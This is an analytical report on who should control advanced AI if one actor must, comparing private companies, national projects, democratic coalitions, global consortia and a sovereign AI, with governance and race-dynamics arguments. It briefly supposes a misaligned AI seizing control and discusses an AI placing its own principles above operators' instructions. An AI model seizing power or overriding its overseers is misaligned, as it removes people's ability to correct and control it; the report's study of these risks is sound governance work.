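# Who should control advanced AI if one actor must: companies, governments, coalitions and AI itself compared

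## What a single controlling role over AI would be, and who might hold it

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Some researchers expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field, and think whoever builds it first could gain power over everyone else. That actor would decide how to build and use the most capable AI, and could stop anyone else from rivalling it. This report calls that position the controlling role, and the actor in it the holder. Nobody holds the role today, and it may never exist. The report asks who should hold it because there may be little time left to choose if it does come about.

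### Singletons and decisive leads

The most general description of such an arrangement comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. At a minimum, this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

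This definition leaves open who or what the agency is. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, as would a friendly superintelligent machine if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also counts a world whose advanced cultures have all converged on the same values, since those values would steer it much as a government might. An ordinary world government can be a singleton, but it would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A singleton need not run people's lives. A machine could limit itself to a few background tasks, such as guaranteeing security, and people might barely notice it from day to day.

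On this account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. The standard example is an arms race, in which every state would be better off if all of them stopped, but none dares to stop alone. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, though he granted that all of civilisation would suffer if it turned out to be a bad one. Part of his evidence is the long movement from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. A trend towards larger units is at best weak evidence that they will eventually merge into one, and Bostrom himself names cryptography as a technology that could work against the trend.

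The controlling role is narrower. It includes the first of Bostrom's two powers, at least where AI is concerned, but need not include the second. A holder might shut down every rival AI project and still leave taxes and borders to the existing states. Whether anyone could force the holder to leave these to states depends on how far its AI is ahead of everyone else's.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. How large an advantage this requires depends on the circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might no longer be enough. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because a dominant actor has to be safe from attack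 itself. For example, a state that can devastate its enemies with nuclear weapons still cannot rule them if they can strike back.

An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to form a singleton, or decline to use it. States could also form a singleton by treaty without any of them having such an advantage.

### From the first AGI project to a world government

In *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note that the research organisation Forethought published as work in progress, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain how the first project to build AGI could gain a large enough lead to become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it.

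1. The project can align its AGI. That is, it can make the system reliably pursue the goals and limits its builders meant it to have.
2. The project must choose what to align the AGI to. It writes a model specification, a document that states how the model should behave and whom it should obey. The most obvious choice is to give the project's own governing board the last word wherever the document is unclear and whenever someone wants to change it. By default the board then controls the AGI and the later systems that the project builds.
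3. AI systems take over the research that improves AI, and progress becomes very rapid. This is an intelligence explosion. If it is large enough, AGI soon gives way to superintelligence.
4. The project's lead over the rest of the world grows into a decisive strategic advantage, unless other actors check it quickly.
5. From that point the project determines what happens next. It might hand power back, for instance by giving political leaders the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which whoever has them can run). But that would be the project's choice.

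The second step is close to current practice, since at least one leading company already writes such a document and reserves the final say for itself. The fourth step is the most open to challenge. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that a superintelligent project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm the other military powers without bloodshed, sabotage rival projects and seize the resources of space. They rightly call this speculative, since no one has observed anything like it and the note contains no model for estimating how likely it is.

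Much also depends on what counts as AGI. MacAskill's companion note for Forethought, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), uses a demanding definition, under which the system must do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. It is a short step from such a system to automated AI research. Under a looser definition, the third step would need much more argument.

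How far the lead grows depends on three features of the intelligence explosion: its speed, its scale and its concentration. Speed matters because the faster capability grows, the larger the gap in capability that a given lead in time produces. Suppose one project is six months ahead of the next. If capability, however measured, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times (2^6) as capable.

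Scale is how long the rapid progress lasts, and so how capable the resulting superintelligence becomes. If progress reached a limit after a few doublings, the runner-up would reach the same limit six months later, unless the leader had used that time to stop the runner-up. Concentration is the extent to which the rapid progress can happen without third parties. Foreign suppliers can stall a project that needs new chips from them, but they have much less leverage over one that improves its AI only through software research on machines it already owns.

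Forethought claims only that nobody knows how fast, sustained and concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, and that the evidence does not rule out one that is extreme in all three respects. That is a good reason to prepare for this scenario, but not to expect it. Forethought calls an intelligence explosion "fairly likely", but gives no probability that it would be large enough to support the fourth step. How large a lead any real project has is a separate, empirical question.

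They also allow for different outcomes. AGI might change little at first, because bottlenecks slow further progress, competitors soon catch up and governments cope with the effects. Governments might respond wisely and coordinate globally. Or the first step might fail and a misaligned AI might take over, which would make the membership of the project's board matter little.

Some kinds of project are more likely than others to gain sole control over AI. A private company is the least likely, since its government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company and can take it over by force. A government project faces no stronger power at home, but foreign states might threaten to go to war or withhold essential chipmaking components unless it shared the model weights. A consortium of governments would be harder to threaten because it would have more hard power and fewer potential adversaries,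 and its members could cover the whole chip supply chain.

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the world-government scenario makes a coalition of democracies more desirable as the first AGI project, but by their own reasoning such a coalition is also harder for outsiders to stop than a company or a single state. They acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote to the LessWrong copy of their note, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, where they concede that pushing for government leadership might concentrate power further because governments face fewer checks than companies do. They therefore do not claim that a coalition is best all things considered.

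### The five candidates

Five kinds of actor come up, as proposals or as fears, in discussions of who might hold the role.

- A private AI company could build AGI first and keep control of it, with authority resting in its chief executive, its board or its shareholders. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, defends a version in which people and funds around the world buy shares while the host government sets the rules for safe development.
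- A national government could centralise AGI development in one project under its direct control. In the United States, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the Defense Production Act may allow this, because it lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and lets the president control the supply of essential materials.
- A coalition of democracies could sponsor and oversee a joint project. Forethought's version includes the United States and takes as its model Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites.
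- A global consortium would bring in states of every political kind, perhaps under the United Nations. MacAskill considers a UN-led project more legitimate than a democratic coalition and likelier to include China, but less feasible.
- An AI system could rule in its own right as a sovereign AI, one that acts on its own judgement towards broad goals without awaiting orders (the phrase can also mean a country's domestic AI industry, which is a different subject). People might install such a system on purpose, hoping for Bostrom's friendly machine, or a misaligned system might seize the position.

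Of these, only the company exists in roughly working form. Bostrom observed in 2025 that no international organisation was running a frontier AGI effort and that, as far as the public knew, no national government was either. One candidate can also turn into another. Forethought expects that if a private project came close to AGI, the relevant government would step in, creating a government-led project in haste and without other countries. If so, people arguing about which company deserves the role may in effect be arguing about which company a government will take over.

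### The formal holder and the people at the controls

Naming the formal holder of the role only partly answers the question of who controls the AI. The formal holder is the body that has the role on paper, such as a board of directors, a president or a council of member states. The people who can directly change what the AI does are those who write its specification, train the model and give it orders, and they may be separate from the formal holder and have different interests.

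One existing example is the constitution that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published in January 2026. Anthropic says that *Claude's Constitution* has a crucial role in training and is the "final authority" on its vision for the model. The document recognises three kinds of principal, meaning parties whose instructions the model should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users of those products. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article for the *California Law Review*, describes Anthropic's instructions as taking precedence over those of operators, and operators' over those of users. The ranking has limits, as Anthropic writes that it does not want blind obedience even towards itself. It instead asks the model not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on the model.

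But somebody has to decide which humans are appropriately sanctioned, and the document points back to the company that wrote it. Lisa Klaassen and Ralph Schroeder's *The Code Is Not the Law* (2026) points out that different people write, enforce and interpret the laws under a state's constitution, whereas one company drafts, applies and revises this document. The published text also may not cover every model. On whether the constitution would govern Claude when the US military uses it, a company spokesperson acknowledged that models for the military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Readers of the public document therefore can't tell what instructions those models follow.

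A coalition, unlike a company, might place the formal holder of the role and the people who train the AI in different organisations. Under Forethought's proposal, the member governments would hold the role and settle the fundamentals of the specification, while one or more contractors such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would develop the AI. The governments' decisions on those fundamentals would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its constitution, and governments that had only voted on a specification would be less able than the developer to notice such a mismatch.

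A sovereign AI is an unusual case because it takes no orders. But people would still have chosen its goals and trained it, and those choices would govern its behavior even after those people had lost the power to revise them. One reader who replied to *Thoughts on AGI and world government* thought this was also true of many supposedly obedient systems. In this reader's view, an AI whose deepest values include rejecting anything that would overthrow human rule has already taken over. That stretches the word "takeover", but projects do face a trade-off, because the more firmly they build a rule into an AI, the less any human holder can undo it later.

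### Four tests for a holder

A candidate passes the test of capability if it can build the most capable AI and secure it. This requires money, chips, electricity and researchers, as well as protection against theft, because rivals may soon be running the same system if the model weights leak.

Accountability is the ability of people outside the holder to learn what it does, overrule it and remove it. Each of these depends on the others. For example, a legislature with the right to dismiss a project's director will have no reason to do so if it never hears what the project is doing.

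A few insiders could capture the role, taking its powers for themselves while the formal holder keeps it only in name. An insider is a person with privileged access to the AI or to the body that controls it, such as an executive, an engineer, an official or an officer. In a company, this could happen without any change to the articles of incorporation. Forethought describes how a chief executive might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them, or start to ignore their demands once AGI exists.

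Legitimacy is the holder's right to rule, judged by whom it represents, who agreed to it and by what procedure. A holder can have either legitimacy or accountability without the other. For example, a worldwide referendum could install a holder that nobody could later remove. A few governments running a joint project could check one another carefully without having asked most of humanity whether it wanted the project.

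The answers may change over time. Bostrom argues that governance structures will come under great strain as an intelligence explosion approaches, so an arrangement has to keep its integrity throughout the process as well as work at the start. A threat to withhold chips or seize a company may be a powerful check on the day AGI arrives but useless a year later. The tests also conflict with each other. If a government can seize a company at any moment, the company is easier to hold to account but less likely to end up with the role.

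## A private AI company or its leaders

If a company controlled advanced AI, its chief executive might run the company personally, or a board might run it under a charter that also binds the founders. A third possibility is the widely owned company that Bostrom proposes. A good argument for one of these arrangements may not support the others.

### A chief executive in personal control

One leading AI developer is already close to being controlled by one person. In 2026 Elon Musk merged xAI, which makes the Grok models, into his rocket company SpaceX. According to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*, he controls roughly 85% of SpaceX's votes. He owns about 94% of the shares that carry ten votes each, while the shares offered to the public carry one. Mint describes firing him as nearly impossible. Shareholders who together own less than 3% of the stock cannot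 sue the company, and an arbitration requirement stops investors from joining class actions.

If such a company built AGI, the chief executive could decide what the model specification says and fire any employee who objected. Forethought considers de facto autocracy likely if a company aligns its AGI to its chief executive. This seems right, provided the company also gains a large enough lead to control advanced AI. A dictator ordinarily needs thousands of people to carry out orders, and some may refuse. A workforce of AI systems that obey one person would remove most of that difficulty.

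SpaceX defends the arrangement in its prospectus by saying that Musk has driven its growth and innovation. That is a reason to let him run a rocket company, but not to let him control advanced AI. Musk himself has suggested a stricter standard for Tesla, his car company. He said he wanted enough control to ensure that it "goes in a good direction", but not so much "that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". His position at SpaceX, which now owns the AI models, appears to fail that standard.

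### A company under its board and charter

Anthropic has a more elaborate structure. Its filing for a public share sale in October 2026 creates five classes of stock and offers only one of them to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains who gets which votes:

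- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to have five independent trustees, holds a single Class T share. With it the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board.
- The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a company of their own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it.
- Public investors can buy Class A shares with one vote each. All of these shares together carry the remaining 49.9%.

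Employees and business partners receive the other two classes, which have few voting rights. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to act through the directors it chooses. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as letting the founders largely run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Anthropic's chief executive still has much less formal power than Musk, because he has only one of the seven founders' votes. But the people best placed to check him are a small group of colleagues and trustees whom the public did not choose. Formal powers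 may also fail in practice. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2023 but had to take him back within days.

### The safety-minded founder's argument

Founders who believe that AI could kill everyone have to explain why they are building it. Anthropic argues in its constitution for Claude that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic's filing applies similar reasoning to particular people, calling its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

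The argument has some force. If someone will build AGI soon anyway, a careful company that drops out only improves the chances of a less careful one. But every rival can say the same, and Musk made a version of the argument when he asked for more control of Tesla before building up its AI. If three companies each sincerely believe that the other two are reckless, each has a reason to go faster, and all three end up with less time for safety work. At most one of them can be the most careful, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

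A company's willingness to give something up for safety would be better evidence than its founder's description of himself. Anthropic warns investors in a filing that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. However, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. It will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. He also reports that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A careful company might still train its models differently from a careless one, but competition pushes both towards a similar pace.

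Even if the argument succeeds, it only supports a company leading the race, not holding control after the race is over. Being careful engineers doesn't give people a right to govern everyone else. Also, once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their special share has lapsed, its directors will serve staggered three-year terms, and the case for trusting the founders will give little reason to trust their successors.

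OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI" were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom's model has one version with several competing companies, which is close to the present situation, and another with a single company, which he calls AGI Corp. He does not favor either, but only the single-company version would put one actor in control of advanced AI. Its main advantage is that a company without close competitors could pause at a dangerous point to test its safeguards, whereas a company in a tight race would lose its lead by pausing.

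AGI Corp would be a publicly traded company, probably in the United States. Governments that wanted it to get far ahead could give it subsidies and tax breaks, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips, and let it buy those competitors without antitrust action. The host government could forbid particular products or halt development of more advanced models.

The company could issue several classes of shares with equal claims on profit but different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, Class A shares carry one vote, Class B ten and Class C a thousand. Anyone in the world might buy Class A, while the other two might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Key parties could receive Class C as founder shares. Bostrom wants both profits and votes to be spread widely, but these numbers would allow votes to be concentrated. If a company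 had 999,000 Class A shares and 1,000 Class C shares, the Class C shareholders would have 0.1% of the stock and just over half of the votes.

Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of the United States' strategic rivals, could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom argues that giving rivals a lawful way to share in the profits and some of the decisions might make them less desperate to race or to sabotage the project. It would also give wealthy and politically powerful people everywhere a personal interest in protecting the company. He calculates that influence would be less unequal across the world than under an American national project. But he concedes that shares alone would not persuade rivals to give up their own AI programmes today.

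#### Protection from expropriation

Foreigners will buy shares only if they expect to keep them. The United States would therefore promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. The company could also put some intellectual property in overseas holding companies and place data centres and model weights abroad, so that no single government could seize everything.

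Bostrom also suggests a remote kill switch. Several countries would hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages to the company's American data centres, which would stop if too few messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the centres needed four messages to keep running, six countries would have to withhold theirs to shut the centres down. A determined government with physical possession of the buildings might be able to disable the switch.

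Bostrom's model builds on existing property law, which he trusts more than any institution designed for AGI. Courts, investors and officials already know how to apply that law, and many powerful people would lose if it broke down. A new treaty organisation would be untested and might take years to set up. Today's AI companies and their investors would also be more likely to accept his model than one that put them out of business.

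The weak point is that existing property law has never had to protect a company that might become more powerful than the state enforcing it. Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be more exposed than defence contractors, because they could earn enormous profits, employ few people and be blamed for job losses. One critic objected that under Donald Trump the US government cannot credibly guarantee anything. Bostrom replied in 2025 that foreign demand for American assets remained strong and that yields on 30-year government bonds were not high by historical standards. But investors' confidence that a government will repay its debts is weak evidence that it would not interfere with the most valuable company in history.

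#### The dual veto

In a nationalised project, the government alone decides whether to go ahead. Under Bostrom's model, both the company and the government must approve a project, which he calls a dual veto. This could stop more dangerous projects. If each party blocked half of them and their mistakes were unrelated, only a quarter would get past both. If both made the same mistakes, half would still get through, as with a single veto.

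The company's and government's mistakes might become more alike just when the second veto mattered most. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow for a rapid intelligence explosion, in which much would depend on the judgement of whoever held the key posts. He suggests bringing company and government closer together, for example through a standing task force of senior officials or government representatives inside the company. Officials would then learn of problems sooner, but they would also rely on the company's information and might come to share its outlook. A veto can also only stop things, so it offers no protection if both parties want to use the AI against everyone else.

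Bostrom presents the model mainly as an option for the period between now and full superintelligence. He hopes that by then people will see more clearly what the situation requires and will have superintelligent advisers. But his proposal has no expiry date or procedure for handing over power, and a company that had been in control for several years could be very hard to replace.

Since Bostrom wrote, Anthropic's planned listing has moved ownership closer to his model, but control hardly at all. The listing would let investors buy a share of the profits, but not outvote the founders or choose most of the directors.

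#### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, objected that the model would legitimise giving founders and early investors extra influence over the future, or at least enormous returns. He thinks they deserve neither, because they made human extinction more likely by building AGI companies. He had declined to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, partly to avoid signalling that another AI company was a good idea. KSL reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic in October 2026.

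Bostrom replied that the economy generally does not tie financial rewards to how much people raise or lower the risk of extinction. He sees a presumption against retroactively confiscating money from people who invested under the existing rules, and suggests that praise and blame are a better way to respond to their actions. Governments could still tax the winners more heavily, for instance by adding ten percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion. Only rates approaching 100% would be incompatible with his model.

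Bostrom's reply is reasonable about money, but it does not address influence, because a tax on gains leaves a founder's votes untouched. Anthropic's Class F share shows that voting power and profit can be separate, since it carries 50.1% of the general votes but no right to any profit. Bostrom's reply is also mainly about the past. If the next founders expect to keep both the money and the votes, they have more reason to take the same risks.

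### Whether a government could still take the company over

One argument that a company would be the safest holder of advanced AI is that its government could always seize it. Forethought agrees that seizure is a real check, but does not conclude that a company should go first. It expects the state to take over hastily, which would still result in a national project, but a badly prepared one.

Forethought's other objection is that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for exercising political power. A shareholder who dislikes a company's management can sell the shares or go to court, and a customer can buy elsewhere. But nobody could leave a company that governed the world, and a court could do little against a company stronger than the police who enforce the court's rulings. Bostrom, answering a related worry, has pointed out that public officials also misuse their powers, and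 that critics need a reason to think companies are worse. One reason is that constitutions are at least designed to limit political power, through elections and separate branches of government, whereas company charters mostly rely on a state to limit the company's power.

A government can also control a company without seizing it. Bostrom observes that the US government owns no stake in most of its large defence contractors but controls them closely, as their main customer and through security clearances, export rules and officials who work inside their plants. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually happens gradually, through public shareholdings, dependence on government contracts and national-security vetoes. On this view, a sudden takeover is unlikely in most democracies, and a state could build up control before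 AGI arrives. This is the best reply to Forethought's prediction of haste.

The American record in 2026 partly supports it. Dolan recounts in *Automatic for the people?* that the government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and that Trump was open to taking shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders went further, proposing a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. By late October, Ackerman (2026) was arguing in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that such a dangerous technology could not be left to oligarchs.

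But companies also influence the government. According to Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, Trump was due to sign an order in May with a 90-day government review of new models. He called off the signing hours beforehand, after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks argued that the review would slow American companies in their competition with China. Under the order he signed in June, the government asks companies for models up to 30 days before release, and they may decline. Courts can also restrain the government. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a compilation for investors, lists an August 2026 ruling that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic with a supply-chain designation. In ordinary times this restraint protects companies from abuse, but it also means that a government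 that obeys the law cannot count on acting quickly.

A government that relied on seizure would have to recognise the danger while it was still stronger than the company. It would also have to want to stop the company, which is doubtful if the government's leaders were profiting from the AI or sharing in its use. If the seizure succeeded, whoever led the government would gain the company's powers. This might do little to protect people in other countries, who could neither seize the company nor vote in the host country's elections.

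Bostrom's safeguards also conflict with this check. Model weights stored overseas, foreign kill switches and treaties against nationalisation would reassure investors by making the company harder to seize, so the better they worked, the less anyone could rely on the government to take it over. He could answer that the government could still ban dangerous projects, but a company willing to defy a ban would have less to fear if the government could no longer seize its machines.

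## A national government project

A government that seized an AI company at the last minute would control advanced AI without having prepared for it. Supporters of a national project want the state to take charge earlier and with a plan. Most of them have the United States in mind, because the leading companies are there.

### The case for state control

The best-known version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presented this mainly as a forecast. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), which checks his predictions up to May 2026, found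 that most of the technical ones were holding up. The companies had not merged and Congress had not provided the trillions, but some of his deadlines had not yet passed.

Aschenbrenner also thinks the state is the least bad option. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a year-long study for the company Gladstone AI, examines how a national government project could succeed or fail. It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and constitutional lawyers.

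Aschenbrenner and the Harrises argue for a national project mainly on security grounds. A country that builds superintelligence first gains little if a rival can steal the model weights. US agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies can, so Beijing may sometimes know more than Washington about OpenAI's latest work. Security professionals described a realistic scenario in which an American company gets close to superintelligence, Chinese agents steal what they need to reproduce it, and they then quietly sabotage the company while Chinese developers finish the work. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises both doubt that a private company could withstand a determined state without help from the intelligence agencies.

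Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, so outsiders can't check how much theft there has been. State projects leak too, as the Manhattan Project did to the Soviet Union. Even if the security argument is right, it only shows that the state should protect the AI, not command it. The Harrises themselves want much stronger security at the existing companies whether or not the government starts a project.

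Aschenbrenner also argues that the government should command superintelligence, because he expects it to be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon in existence, and democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the military. If someone must have such a weapon, he prefers an arrangement with a track record. He calls this argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-lasting institutions over newly designed ones. He points out that the American military could already seize power, but laws, courts and officers who would refuse illegal orders have restrained it for a very long time. The special governance structures of AI companies, he argues, collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

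Like Bostrom's AGI Corp, a single national project that was well ahead could slow down without losing its lead. For example, it might delay the next training run by three months if tests of a new system gave ambiguous results. Aschenbrenner thinks the government would handle such decisions better than competing startups, though he is not confident that it would handle them competently.

### Who would give the orders

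Neither proposal requires the government to employ the researchers. Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between cloud companies, AI developers and the government, in which the developers might have a relationship with the Pentagon like Boeing's. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials, because even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project.

Harris and Harris would probably have the Department of Energy supervise the project, with support from the intelligence agencies and the military's cyber command. Most of the experts they asked doubted that a government department could run day-to-day frontier AI research, so the companies would continue to do that. Investors would still earn returns on some of the results, because the government could hardly pay for everything. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure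 in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal discretionary budget.

On paper, authority would run from the president and Congress to a department, then to a project director, and then to the company staff who instruct the AI. The last step is the hardest to control because someone instructing a superintelligence could ask for almost anything, whereas the operators of a nuclear weapon have few choices beyond where to aim it and whether to launch it. The Harrises therefore want a way to check instructions before the most dangerous models receive them. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently, and nobody could query a highly persuasive AI alone. Overseers would talk to the researchers directly instead of relying on managers' accounts.

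They don't say how many people would have to approve a major decision, which decisions would count as major, or how anyone would remove a compromised leader. They also warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. Without these details, government control could mean anything from shared control by several institutions to rule by one official.

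### The same power at home

Those who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the most important objection. It accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that racing would defeat its own purpose.

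An AI that could overpower China's armed forces could also overpower anyone inside the United States. Whoever controlled it, whether a project director, a company or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed. Winning a race to build such an AI, even in the name of democracy, could therefore end democracy in the United States.

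This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's Burkean argument. The long record of American institutions comes entirely from a world where rulers depended on other people to carry out their orders, and an obedient AI workforce would largely end that dependence. Harris and Harris, who are much more sympathetic to a national project, agree that the checks and balances that American democracy depends on "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence".

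Supporters of an American project reply that a private company would concentrate power just as dangerously, and that a Chinese project would have no democratic checks, while an American one could at least have them from the beginning. Katzke and Futerman themselves suggest one such check. The AI could put moral or constitutional principles ahead of its operators' instructions, as a good soldier refuses an illegal order.

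But the checks would have to be in place before the AI became powerful enough to evade them, and they would slow the project down. The Harrises acknowledge this, and add that security requires the group in control to be small. So an American project could be safer than a company that answers to its founder, but only if the government designed the checks beforehand and accepted the delay. A project begun in a panic would probably lack these checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that a careless project might damage national security more than leaving things as they are.

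### Whether racing would bring on war or loss of control

Nuclear states rarely attack each other directly, because each could retaliate. To give one state a decisive military advantage, superintelligence would have to take away its enemies' ability to retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how some analysts think AI might do this, either by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by creating a missile defence that nothing could get through.

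A nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming would have a reason to attack before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping the war would stay limited. If China could steal the AI, the United States would gain no lasting lead, but security good enough to prevent theft would give China more reason to attack.

The Harrises reply that the United States already faces this risk. They argue that rivals will respond to an American superweapon whether a company or the government builds it, and are more likely to sabotage it than to start a nuclear war. This is partly right, but an official project would probably increase the risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that other countries could see it as an attempt to develop powerful weapons, and that the government might even describe it that way. The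 Harrises also want the project to delay China's progress, which would give China another reason to retaliate.

Another reply is that superintelligence may not be so decisive. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligent AI. If he is right, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to race. Governments that wrongly feared a first strike might still be quick to use their weapons in a crisis.

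Racing also makes it harder to keep control of the AI. A decisive advantage probably requires capabilities to improve very quickly, since rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. But rapid improvement leaves little time to work out how to control each new system, and methods that worked on one may fail on the next. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises would answer that a large lead gives a project time to be careful. However, a large lead would also provoke an attack. China might hold off if it thought it could still win, but it would think that only if the race were close, and a close race would leave everyone little time for safety.

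Katzke and Futerman use game theory to argue that the two countries could avoid this. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The text implies that if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, although the paper's table mistakenly swaps these two numbers. They call this a trust dilemma because each state does best by doing whatever the other does.

Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which equals 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, even a fairly distrustful government should hold back.

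But this result depends on winning alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 11, racing would be worth 1 + 10p, which is always more than 10p, so the United States should race whatever it expected China to do. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The main disagreement is about what the winner would get. Katzke and Futerman think the winner would probably get war, an uncontrolled AI or despotism, while supporters of a national project think a well-run one could avoid all three.

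The two sides also disagree about trust. According to the Harrises, no national security professional they spoke to takes seriously the idea of cooperating with China or Russia on this, and chips that could prove compliance are years away. Katzke and Futerman reply that monitoring would not need to be close to perfect, because both states would do so much better by holding back than by racing. They also think monitoring is feasible because the data centres would be too large to hide. The Harrises agree about the data centres, since their experts all thought China would notice an American superintelligence project. However, it is harder to find out what is being trained in a data centre than to detect the data centre itself.

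### The 2026 dispute over nationalisation

By 2026 American politicians and commentators were debating state ownership of AI companies, often for reasons that had little to do with beating China. In an October column, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued that the public should take the companies from their owners. Some readers thought he wanted a bailout, so in November he clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing (Ackerman 2026). He sees the issue as one of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act to force the companies to comply.

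That law gives the government power over contracts and supplies, but taking a company would require compensation under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution. Ackerman might not need ownership, though, since *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that direct control could have much the same result as nationalisation.

Ackerman's argument has a larger gap about who would be in charge after confiscation. He objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, but confiscation could leave that same state in control of the AI. The public would gain control from the oligarchs only if it could control the officials who took over.

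Adam Thierer made the opposite case in June in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. He argues that under either, officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, whereas competition between many companies shows which ideas work. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. This is a good argument against treating AI as a state-run industry while several companies are competing. It is weaker if one company is about to leave the others behind, because little competition would soon be left to protect.

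The Trump administration was considering something much smaller. In June, Donald Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In July, OpenAI reportedly offered 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) described the idea as a president demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone.

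A 5% stake in an AI company would give the government money but very little say over what the AI does. It would also give officials a financial reason not to restrain the company. Even a much larger stake might not bring control, because some founders hold special shares that carry most of the votes. Government control of AI and a public share of its profits are therefore different goals, although people may call both nationalisation.

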